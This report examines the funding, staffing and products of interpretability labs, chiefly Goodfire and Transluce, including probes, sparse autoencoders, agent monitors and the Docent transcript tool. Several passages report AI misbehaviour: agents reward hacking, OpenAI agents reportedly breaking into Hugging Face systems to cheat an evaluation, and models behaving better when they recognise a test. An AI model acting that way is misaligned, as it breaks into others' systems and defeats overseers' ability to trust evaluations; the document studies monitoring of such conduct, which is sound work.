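# Nonprofit and venture-backed interpretability laboratories: money, people, computing power and what they produce

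## What interpretability laboratories do and how they are financed

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, mostly by examining the computations inside it. A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic steps with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers automatically, without a programmer choosing them. As the network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone who runs the network can record all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

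Interpretability researchers hope to fill the gaps left by testing models from the outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several of these gaps. A model may have seen the test questions during training, may reach right answers by a shortcut that fails elsewhere, or may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Barez, Wu and colleagues also concede that much of the field assumes that understanding models leads to making them safer, and that researchers have barely tested this assumption. Funders of interpretability are therefore supporting research whose practical value is still disputed.

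### What the research produces

Interpretability laboratories produce explanations of how a model does one particular thing. They also produce methods that others can repeat, software for running experiments, and trained components, which are small auxiliary networks that other researchers can load alongside a model.

The simplest such component is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons, whose average activations on texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction, and the probe checks how closely the activations on a new text line up with it. Real networks have thousands of dimensions.

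Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They worked mainly on Llama models, among them Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and which Meta lets anyone download. From a pool of more than 20,000 questions on biographies, court cases and scientific topics, they drew prompts that invite a lot of detail, and had the model answer them at length. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and marked it as supported or not. The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it takes the activations *h* at a layer near the end of the network and computes

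*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* comes out high on invented entities and low elsewhere.

On long answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen invented entity higher than a randomly chosen genuine one 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A method that needs more computation, because the model answers repeatedly and the answers are compared for differences in meaning, scored 0.71. These figures are less certain because the labels contain errors. A human who checked 50 labels agreed with Claude on 84 percent. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text adapted from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unaltered entities.

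A probe finds only what researchers chose to look for, so sparse autoencoders attempt to find categories from the network itself. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to represent the activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a very large set, and then try to name each feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

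*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's GPT-4o, shows the three steps on one feature. The texts that activated the feature most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". To test the name, they artificially raised the feature's activation while the model was writing, then read the output. Of the features they examined, this one pushed the model most strongly towards misaligned answers. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe's score, because a probe alone can only show that the activations and the property are correlated.

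Feature names still warrant some caution. Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, different teams were finding different features in the same model, a feature thought to mean "God" responded to many kinds of vaguely religious text, and feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. However, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported in October 2026 that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early and small language model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture.

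### What the work needs

All of this takes researchers, computing power, access to a model's internals, and engineering.

Interpretability researchers are expensive to hire because the big AI developers also want them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, has advertised research and engineering jobs at $250,000 to $500,000 a year.

The computing power needed varies enormously with the method. Fitting a probe takes little once the labels exist, but sparse autoencoders can take much more. Google DeepMind (2024) built Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, using about 15 percent as much computing as it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

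Access depends first on permission. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download these open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, run them, and record and alter their activations without asking the developer. The developers of most leading commercial models keep the weights secret and sell access through an interface that takes in text and returns text. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that such interfaces withhold the activations on which interpretability research depends. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and distinguishes it from white-box access, in which an auditor can inspect weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.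 For a closed model, white-box and outside-the-box access require the developer's consent, which can come with conditions. Outside researchers, for example, would have needed OpenAI's agreement to find the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o.

Outsiders tend to forget how much engineering interpretability research needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory, spread over several machines, before an experiment can start. They also reviewed 184 interpretability papers. Of those written since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25 percent, although far better open-weight models were available. Being able to download the larger models for free was evidently not enough for most researchers to use them. The count dates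 from 2024, and the models have changed since, but running a very large one is still difficult.

### Who employs the researchers, and who pays

The author list of the review by Sharkey and colleagues represents the field fairly well. It includes staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of nonprofits such as FAR AI and EleutherAI, of the company Goodfire, and of several universities. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compiled the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

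Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) fund their own interpretability teams. These teams can study their employer's unreleased models, but the employer decides what they may publish. Laboratories outside these companies and universities have to raise their own money, and the legal form they choose largely determines where they can seek it.

A 501(c)(3), a type of US nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, has no owners. Foundations and individuals fund it, often through grants lasting one or a few years, and donors can generally deduct their gifts from their taxable income. They expect work on a cause they care about, but they get no shares or claim on a surplus. A board of directors governs the nonprofit and usually picks its own successors, although a donor who covers a large part of the budget has informal influence. The nonprofit may pay competitive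 salaries and charge for its services, but it may not distribute profits. Transluce says earned revenue makes up about 20 percent of its funding.

A charity has no shares to sell, so nobody can buy it in the ordinary sense. A company can buy the charity's software at a fair price, and the money stays in the charity. If the charity closes, whatever is left must go to another charitable or public purpose. A company can also hire away the charity's staff without paying the charity anything.

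A venture-backed company raises money by issuing new shares, which investment funds that specialize in young companies buy at a price that implies a value for the whole firm. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new cash, the investors received 12 percent of the company. They earn no interest and have no repayment date. They profit when they sell the shares at a higher price, typically through a takeover or a stock-market listing. Most startups never get that far, so a fund looks for companies that could return many times its investment. A fund usually lasts about ten years, which limits how long it can wait to sell.

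Venture investors also tend to ask for rights beyond a plain share of the company. The lead investor in a round often takes a board seat, and investors as a group can often veto a sale. Their shares commonly carry a liquidation preference, which lets them take their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If an investor pays $150 million for 12 percent and the company later sells for $500 million, the 12 percent is worth only $60 million. The investor therefore uses the preference to take $150 million, leaving $350 million for everyone else. If the company sells for $5 billion, the 12 percent is worth $600 million, so the investor gives up the preference. Other investors' claims would complicate these sums. Founders and staff mostly hold ordinary shares or options on them, so they gain little unless the company sells for a high price.

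Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and Salesforce Ventures, one of its investors, still described it as one in 2026. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. It can pay dividends, and its shareholders can sell it. In Delaware, where most venture-backed US startups incorporate, the directors must balance the public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. But the shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance. The legal form helps protect a board that wants to refuse a lucrative but harmful deal, though it would be hard to use against a board that wants to accept one. After a sale, the shareholders keep the proceeds and the new owner decides what happens to the research.

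In the press release for Goodfire's first funding round, in 2024, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led the round, called interpretability a "critical layer of the AI stack", meaning that other AI companies will need to build on it. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, joined the next round. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the investment as a bet on making neural networks understandable and steerable, according to Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*. A developer with that motive may want the knowledge at least as much as the money it could make by selling its shares.

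### Why open tools are a public good

A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. One laboratory's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's, and once the files are in a public repository under an open licence, charging for them is nearly impossible. Economists call this a public good, and textbooks predict that markets will supply too little of it because everyone who would benefit has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. The fact-checked answers that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probe fit this description well. They were expensive to make, answers from one model were also used to train probes for others, and the researchers gave the datasets away.

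Yet a company, Google DeepMind, made what may be the largest release of this kind. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers sparse autoencoders and related tools for every size of the open-weight Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To build them, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

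Economists also have a standard explanation for why firms give products away, which is that doing so can win users for another product, attract staff or improve the firm's reputation. When Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope, it said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Releasing the tools helps outside researchers and also draws them to Google's model. This motive limits what outsiders get, since the tools are made for Gemma and they have no say in whether the company releases a third set. A company whose main product is such tools has less reason to give them away, and it can avoid the public-good problem altogether by keeping them on its own servers and charging for access.

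When it launched in 2024, Transluce gave another reason for openness, largely separate from cost. It argued that developers have a commercial interest in favourable findings about their own models, so outsiders should be able to check the tools as well as the results. A market could supply plenty of good tools without solving this problem, because the obvious customer for an audit is the company being audited.

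It is unclear whether nonprofits that build open tools can keep pace with companies that raise far more money, or whether they need to. If companies have lasting reasons to give good tools away, donors could spend their money better elsewhere. If companies do so only where it helps them earn revenue, a small nonprofit may be worth funding for work that no investor would pay for, such as maintaining shared software or carrying out an inspection whose result a developer might not like. Answering these questions requires evidence from particular laboratories about how much money they raised and from whom, which researchers they kept, what computing power they could get, what they published, and which developers gave them access.

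## Goodfire: investors, products and a reported takeover approach

Goodfire raised about $207 million from investors in the twenty months after its founding in June 2024. In a December 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk, its chief executive, Eric Ho, explained why he preferred a company to a charity. He wrote that for-profit organizations "could potentially scale far more quickly than a non-profit" and would draw on a different pool of resources. He also expected startups working on short-term safety problems to become well placed to tackle long-term ones, without quite intending to. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for an investment firm, quotes the post in its 2025 profile of Goodfire.

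The money did come quickly. Ho's expectation about long-term safety is harder to judge, because it depends on what customers will want and whether they will pay enough for it.

### The funding rounds

In August 2024 Goodfire announced a first round of $7 million, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. At that point the company had little to show investors besides its founders' experience. According to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), Ho had founded the recruiting startup RippleMatch, where Dan Balsam, now Goodfire's chief technology officer, was the founding engineer. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

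Nnamdi Iregbulem, the Lightspeed partner who called interpretability a layer of the AI stack, expected software developers to build Goodfire's tools into their own products as a "fundamental primitive", or basic component. Deng compared the planned product to brain surgery on a model and suggested it could spare developers some expensive retraining.

Menlo Ventures led the next round, which raised $50 million in April 2025. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Menlo investor Deedy Das said Goodfire would help enterprises "truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems".

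Goodfire did not disclose its valuation in the $50 million round. Contrary Research, in its profile of the company, puts it at $200 million, which is probable but unconfirmed. At that valuation, the investors would have bought 25 percent of the company if the figure included the new cash and 20 percent if it did not, and either share would be normal for a young startup. But the profile gets at least one date wrong, placing Goodfire's first partnerships "prior to 2024", before the company existed.

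B Capital, which had invested in the April 2025 round, led Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily published the press release as *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), a headline that misstates the amount. B Capital's partner Yanda Erlich had been chief operating officer of Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine-learning experiments. He said that thousands of its customers' teams could monitor their models but not understand why the models behaved as they did. He was investing in the ability "to truly steer what models learn" and to extract the knowledge they contain.

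Goodfire now wanted to go well beyond debugging. It aimed to change how developers train models, an approach it calls intentional design, and to make scientific discoveries by studying models that other organizations had trained. According to SVDaily, the company describes itself as one of the "neolabs", research-led companies that pursue ideas about training that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected. New investors included DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also supports interpretability research.

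If the $200 million valuation is right and both valuations include the new cash, Goodfire's existing shares became 5.5 times as valuable in ten months. Goodfire's announcement of the round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, cited technical results and well-known partners but did not mention sales. The company said it had halved the rate of hallucinations (invented facts) in one language model and found a possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease.

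### Anthropic's million dollars

Anthropic apparently invested only $1 million in the April 2025 round, but its involvement drew disproportionate attention. PYMNTS put Anthropic first in its headline, *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, and cited a report by the technology news site The Information that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 attributes the $1 million figure to The Information, and AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* gives the same amount. These accounts may all rely on the same reporting. Goodfire's announcement named Anthropic as an investor without giving an amount.

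Anthropic's $1 million was 2 percent of the round and, at a $200 million valuation, bought half a percent of Goodfire. The money would pay two to four researchers for a year at the salaries Transluce has advertised. The stake was too small to give Anthropic control of Goodfire, which could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere.

Goodfire's announcement of the funding round included a statement of support from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This endorsement probably helped Goodfire more than Anthropic's money did, because few investors or corporate customers can judge interpretability research for themselves, and Anthropic has a large team that does it.

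His judgement was partly tied to that of the other investors, however. AIM Research says the money came through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million programme that Anthropic and Menlo Ventures launched together. Menlo led the round and had held shares in Goodfire since 2024. The small stake also helped Goodfire, because Anthropic's competitors had little reason to fear that buying from Goodfire would mean dealing with a branch of Anthropic.

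### Ember

*Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Goodfire's first product in December 2024. Ember let customers read and change what was happening inside a language model without running the model themselves. It worked with two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Goodfire ran on its own servers. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and used language models to name the resulting features. Customers could send text to Ember and see which features became active, or raise and lower them while the model was writing.

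Finding the right feature among so many was difficult, and Contrary Research describes several ways Ember helped. A customer could search the feature names. If the behaviour was hard to name, the customer could supply two sets of example conversations, one with the behaviour and one without, and Ember ranked features by how well they distinguished the two sets. The customer could also describe the desired behaviour in a sentence, and Ember would choose both the features and how far to adjust them.

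In one demonstration, Goodfire tried to stop a Llama model from writing about real people. A search found features for celebrity names and celebrities' relationships, and Goodfire set them to negative values. When asked about Brad Pitt, the altered model called him "a very interesting character" and left out his biography. Contrary Research calls this knowledge removal, but the facts remain in the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the adjustment can still get them.

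Another demonstration used a feature only as a trigger. When the activation of a feature for the Coca-Cola brand rose above a set level, the program paused the model mid-answer, inserted background documents about the brand and let it continue. This saved computing time because the model processed the documents only when the brand came up.

Among the early users, Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, went furthest in putting the technology to everyday use. It needed to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in text in several languages and mark the exact words. In October 2025 Goodfire described the resulting system, which used probes on sparse-autoencoder features. According to the chapter notes in Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire later discussed detection tasks in which sparse autoencoders fell short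 of probes trained directly on the activations. That weakens the commercial case for Ember, because a simple probe doesn't need an expensive catalogue of features.

The other early users that Contrary Research names were Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Both specialize in testing AI models, so they were natural customers, and their use of the product isn't evidence of a mass market.

Ember also probably could not have earned much on its published terms. In 2025 Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one, according to Contrary Research, and limited each organization to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the larger model continuously at that limit for a year would have paid about $50,000. A thousand such customers would have brought in $50 million a year, and real customers would have used less. Goodfire may have agreed to higher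 limits or separate contracts with some customers.

### Scientific partners

Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology research organization, was among Goodfire's earliest collaborators. It had built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of Evo 2's layers. People can check a language model's features by reading the text that activates them, but they cannot read DNA that way, so Goodfire compared the features with sites in the genome that biologists had already mapped. Some features matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes. Others matched viral DNA in bacterial genomes or places where regulatory proteins attach. Contrary Research reports that most of the features tested scored well on F1, which falls when a feature misses real sites or responds to false ones.

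Results that match known biology show that the method works, but they do not by themselves add to biological knowledge. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, made the stronger claim that Goodfire's tools had helped his institute extract "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2.

Goodfire's best-known scientific result came from its work with Prima Mente, a healthcare startup whose model detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, small fragments that dying cells release into the blood. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire's researchers concluded that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which earlier research had not linked to the disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a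 foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes).

Goodfire found that one model relies on fragment length. Whether fragment length would identify Alzheimer's in new patients is a separate clinical question, and a model can also use differences in how laboratories collected or stored the samples. Goodfire lists reducing such confounders among the aims of its scientific work.

Goodfire's other partners include the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, the materials-science organization Radical AI, and Microsoft. Goodfire often writes "partners" where another company might write "customers". This matters for judging its business because a partner may pay for the work or may only contribute a model, data and a famous name, and Goodfire has not said which of its partners pay.

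### Silico

By early 2026 Goodfire had moved away from selling access to features by the token. It had built what it called a model design environment, a set of tools for finding the causes of a model's behaviour, changing them through training, and monitoring the finished model. Its researchers used these tools both on their own and alongside customers. Goodfire said it engaged "deeply and selectively" and was looking for a few design partners who wanted custom models. This resembles contract research more than software sales. Each customer can bring in a large sum but also takes up the time of scarce researchers.

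Silico, which went on sale in April 2026, looks like an attempt to sell the same expertise without the researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Balsam, describes it as a machine-learning research agent for $1,000 a month. Such an agent is a language model that can write code, run an experiment, look at the results and decide what to try next. Goodfire's staff had been using agents like this themselves and published advice on doing so in October 2025. The company now markets versions of Silico for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision.

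Balsam also said in the interview that he now thinks of neural networks in terms of small spaces whose shape carries meaning. The days of the week, for instance, occupy a space of their own inside a larger one for calendar time. He argued against the view behind many people's hopes for sparse autoencoders, that a model holds a large number of independent concepts, each with its own direction and strength. He still accepts that simple linear methods can read features out of a model, so he still sees a use for probes. But a company in so young a field has to expect its products to become outdated quickly. Goodfire had built Ember around lists of separate features only sixteen months before Silico appeared.

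### A monitor for AI agents

Goodfire's monitoring business relies on probes, the cheapest technique in interpretability. Monitoring has become more urgent as companies let AI agents work for hours with little supervision. An agent that has learned to maximize a score may do so without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. As an extreme case, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) cites the hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it while the model is running.

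The usual alternative is to have a second language model read everything the agent does. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost of running the agent. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reuses activations that the first model has to compute anyway. In a Latent Space interview with Deng and Bissell, the hosts describe probes that cause almost no delay and safety filters that act on individual tokens.

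In October 2026 Goodfire brought a probe-based monitor to Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Checking 1,500 sessions with the monitor reportedly cost $51, compared with $233 for the alternative, presumably having a language model read them. The monitor reportedly caught 94 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of the safe ones. These figures are unconfirmed and would depend heavily on which sessions were tested.

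Even if these figures are accurate, what they mean in practice depends on how common bad behaviour is. Suppose 100 sessions out of 10,000 are bad. The probe catches 94 of them but also flags about 860 of the 9,900 safe ones, so roughly nine out of ten alarms are false. No customer would want to shut down an agent because of such an alarm alone. The probe could still serve as a first filter, with a language model checking only the flagged sessions. At the reported prices, this would cost about $490 for the 10,000 sessions, compared with about $1,550 for having the language model read them all. It would still miss the six bad sessions that the probe didn't flag.

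Baseten is a sensible place to sell such a monitor because it has many customers and runs open-weight models, whose activations a probe can read. The models it runs include Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*. SVDaily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026) reports that Baseten handles more than a billion model calls a day.

But the technique is easy to copy. Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, describes a simple version that it built. This version passes each incoming prompt through a small Llama model, collects the activations, and feeds them to a classifier that flags any prompt scoring above 0.5. Large developers have their own probes too. Harry Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reported that Anthropic already uses them to catch problems before an answer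 reaches the user. Goodfire therefore has to sell something beyond the probe, such as better training examples, lower error rates or the work of fitting the monitor into a customer's systems.

### What is known about revenue

Goodfire gave no revenue figure in any of its three funding announcements. It has not said how many customers pay for its products, how much of its revenue comes from software and how much from research contracts, or how much it spends.

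The available evidence is weak. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that the number of tokens passing through Ember was nearly tripling every month, but it did not give the number, and a small number can triple easily. It also estimated the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025. That estimate covers a broad category of software for auditing automated decisions, so it is a poor measure of demand for what Goodfire sells.

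At Silico's price of $1,000 a month, Goodfire would need about 5,200 subscribers to earn $62.5 million a year, or 5 percent of its $1.25 billion valuation. A few large contracts with pharmaceutical companies or AI developers could replace thousands of subscribers, and the investors may well be counting on such contracts.

Goodfire has not published figures on how it funds its research, but investors probably pay for most of it. In this respect, the company resembles a nonprofit that depends on donations. Its investors, like donors, can lose patience, but a takeover could reward them long before revenue from customers covers the company's costs.

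### Other interpretability companies

Goodfire has raised far more than most interpretability startups. Contrary Research compares it with Tilde, which was also founded in 2024 and had raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures. Tilde released tools for applying sparse autoencoders a week before Ember appeared, then began building infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train. Wisent, founded in 2025, had raised no more than £500,000. It builds filters from small sets of contrasting examples. Customers can start using these filters within minutes, but the filters offer less depth of explanation. Reticular works only on models of proteins.

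Some companies treat interpretability as part of a different product. Guide Labs trains language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start, while Martian's main business has been software that sends each request to a suitable model. AE Studio does not depend on venture investors in the same way, because it funds alignment research with some of the proceeds from building software for clients. A company funded this way can choose unprofitable research questions, but only on the scale that its client work allows. AE Studio (2026) described a joint project with Anthropic on training models so that dangerous knowledge sits in separate modules, which the developer can remove before releasing the weights.

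All of these companies may face their hardest competition from organizations that do not sell interpretability. Contrary Research names the developers' own teams and free tools from groups such as EleutherAI as risks to Goodfire. It also warns that large technology companies often hire away a startup's staff without buying the company. With its $207 million, Goodfire is better protected than Tilde or Wisent because it can pay researchers well and work for years without a profitable product.

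### OpenAI's reported approach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI apparently tried to buy Goodfire. That November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. At the time of the talks, OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

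According to IT之家's account of the report, unnamed people with knowledge of the talks said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. IT之家 does not mention a formal offer, a decision by OpenAI's board or a form of payment, so the figure may have been an opening suggestion. People close to a startup can also benefit from press reports that a rich buyer valued it at four times its last price. Still, OpenAI is clearly interested in Goodfire's technology. On 17 November, the day the report appeared, OpenAI announced that researchers from Goodfire and three other outside groups would work inside the company to study its models.

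The two sides did not reach a deal. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed the company could be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. This makes commercial sense, because monitoring a model from the inside requires access to a developer's most closely guarded systems, and Anthropic or Google would be unlikely to give that access to a subsidiary of OpenAI. Goodfire would therefore have lost many potential customers as soon as it was sold.

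Investors also had reason to hesitate. Some may have hoped for much more than $5 billion, even though those who bought shares in February would have roughly quadrupled their money within months. If Anthropic owned half a percent of Goodfire in 2025, the sale would have brought it about $22 million from its chief competitor.

Despite the refusal, Goodfire's directors can consider another takeover approach at any time, and the venture funds among its shareholders will eventually need to sell their shares.

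## Transluce: donations, earned revenue and the price of independence

Transluce is a nonprofit, so unlike Goodfire, it has no shares for OpenAI or anyone else to buy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who came from MIT, launched it in October 2024, two months after Goodfire announced its first funding round of $7 million. Transluce had taken in $6.9 million by the end of that year, nearly all of it in donations. Goodfire has since raised another $200 million.

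### The $11 million appeal

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, Transluce set a target of $11 million "for this year" and hoped to raise $2 million of it through the site. The appeal mentions AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published on 4 December 2025, and Transluce's *Research* page lists an end-of-year fundraiser under 17 December, so "this year" could mean 2025, with much of the money already in hand, or the year ahead. Either way, the money would mostly have paid for work in 2026, because Transluce wanted it for hiring and expansion that could hardly have started sooner.

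Transluce planned to spend about 60 percent, or $6.6 million if donors met the target in full, on scaling up existing research. This would pay for new research engineers, a team to run the computing infrastructure, and ten times as much computing power. Another 15 percent was for evaluating newly released models and urgent risks, from deception to children's safety. Governance work, such as setting standards for evaluators and advising governments, would get 10 percent. Another 10 percent would go to new lines of research, for instance on what goes wrong when several AI systems interact. The last 5 percent was for the office, operations and legal costs.

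It is not yet clear whether donors met the target. US charities report their income on a tax return, Form 990, and with an extension they can file the 2025 form as late as November 2026. Public copies appear later still. Transluce's latest form on Siviq, a site that republishes charities' filings, covers 2024.

Another appeal from the same weeks shows why a fundraising target should not be treated as income. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, sought $6 million by 31 December 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, almost half of it from a funder that matched other donors' gifts. This was still the most successful fundraiser in its history.

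### The accounts for 2024

Transluce files its taxes as Clarity AI Research Inc., the registered name it gives to donors. Its first accounts cover 29 May to 31 December 2024. In those seven months it received $6.87 million in donations and about $40,000 in interest and other income, and earned nothing from selling services. It had seven employees and spent $1.7 million, including $483,000 on information technology, probably mostly for rented computing power.

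In 2024, Transluce spent a quarter of its income and ended the year with $5.2 million in net assets, all free of donor restrictions. At that rate of spending, this would have lasted about 21 months. The founding donations worked much like a startup's first funding round, in which backers pay for work in advance.

The accounts also cast some doubt on the 5 percent that Transluce later budgeted for overhead. Management and general costs were 26 percent of its spending in 2024. That share has probably fallen since, because a new organization has one-off expenses and the category includes part of the founders' salaries, but 5 percent would still be very low.

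The public copy of the form leaves out the donors' names, but its figures suggest that a single private donor gave $300,000. To show that it has broad support, a charity must add up the part of each large private gift that exceeds 2 percent of its total support. Transluce's 2 percent threshold was $138,099 and it reported an excess of $161,901, which together make exactly $300,000. Gifts from other public charities don't count towards the excess, so most of the remaining $6.6 million probably came through such charities. These include donor-advised funds, accounts that let wealthy people give without being named on the recipient's tax form.

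### Set against Goodfire's $150 million

Goodfire has not said how quickly it will spend the $150 million it raised in February 2026. Startups commonly plan for a round to last between eighteen months and three years. The table divides the money evenly over that time and compares the result with two estimates of Transluce's annual income. The lower estimate is the $11 million target. The higher one, $13.75 million, assumes that the target covers only donations and that earned revenue makes up 20 percent of total income.

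| Time in which Goodfire spends $150 million | Spending per year | Multiple of $11 million | Multiple of $13.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $100 million | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 24 months | $75 million | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 36 months | $50 million | 4.5 | 3.6 |

On the simpler measure, Goodfire can spend roughly five to nine times as much per year as Transluce hoped to raise. This comparison is reliable only as an order of magnitude, because it sets a funding round against an annual budget. Goodfire can spend the round as quickly or slowly as it chooses, and can also draw on customers' payments and whatever remains of the $57 million it raised earlier. Most startups try to raise more before the money runs out. Transluce hoped to raise $11 million for one year and has to seek funding again for the next.

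A dollar also buys different things at the two organizations. Goodfire can pay its staff partly in stock options, which cost it no cash, while Transluce has to compete for the same people with salaries alone. But Goodfire has to spend some of its money finding customers. Both differences are hard to quantify.

Salaries probably take up most of Transluce's budget. *Transluce*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In, listed 20 employees in 2026. If all of them earned what Transluce advertises for research jobs, payroll would be $5 million to $10 million a year before benefits. At that level, even a fully successful fundraising appeal would leave little for computing.

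### Docent

Transluce's main product is Docent, a tool for analysing AI agent transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote, the commands it ran and the results it got back. Transluce's *Analyzing Long Agent Transcripts* notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A benchmark score measures how often an agent succeeded, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why it failed or whether it succeeded by cheating, and a person cannot read thousands of them.

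Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors* describes how Docent works. The user loads the transcripts, either by adding a few lines to the program that runs the agent or by uploading files, and asks a question in ordinary language, such as "where is it reward hacking?" Since people disagree about what counts as reward hacking, Docent reads some of the data, asks the user about ambiguous cases and drafts a precise definition, called a rubric. It searches all the transcripts for behaviour that fits the rubric, links each match to the relevant passage and explains why it fits. The user can check a sample of the matches before Docent counts them and charts the results, for example to show how often cheating occurs at different stages of training.

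In one demonstration, Transluce analysed transcripts from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents obey harmful instructions. The agent often remarked that it seemed to be taking part in an evaluation, which makes its refusals less convincing as evidence that it would refuse outside a test.

In another example, described in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Docent was told to pick out the tasks on which the newer model did worse and compare its failed attempts with the older model's successful ones. It then had to work out whether the older model had succeeded because it avoided the newer model's mistakes, since an agent can make a conspicuous mistake but fail for another reason.

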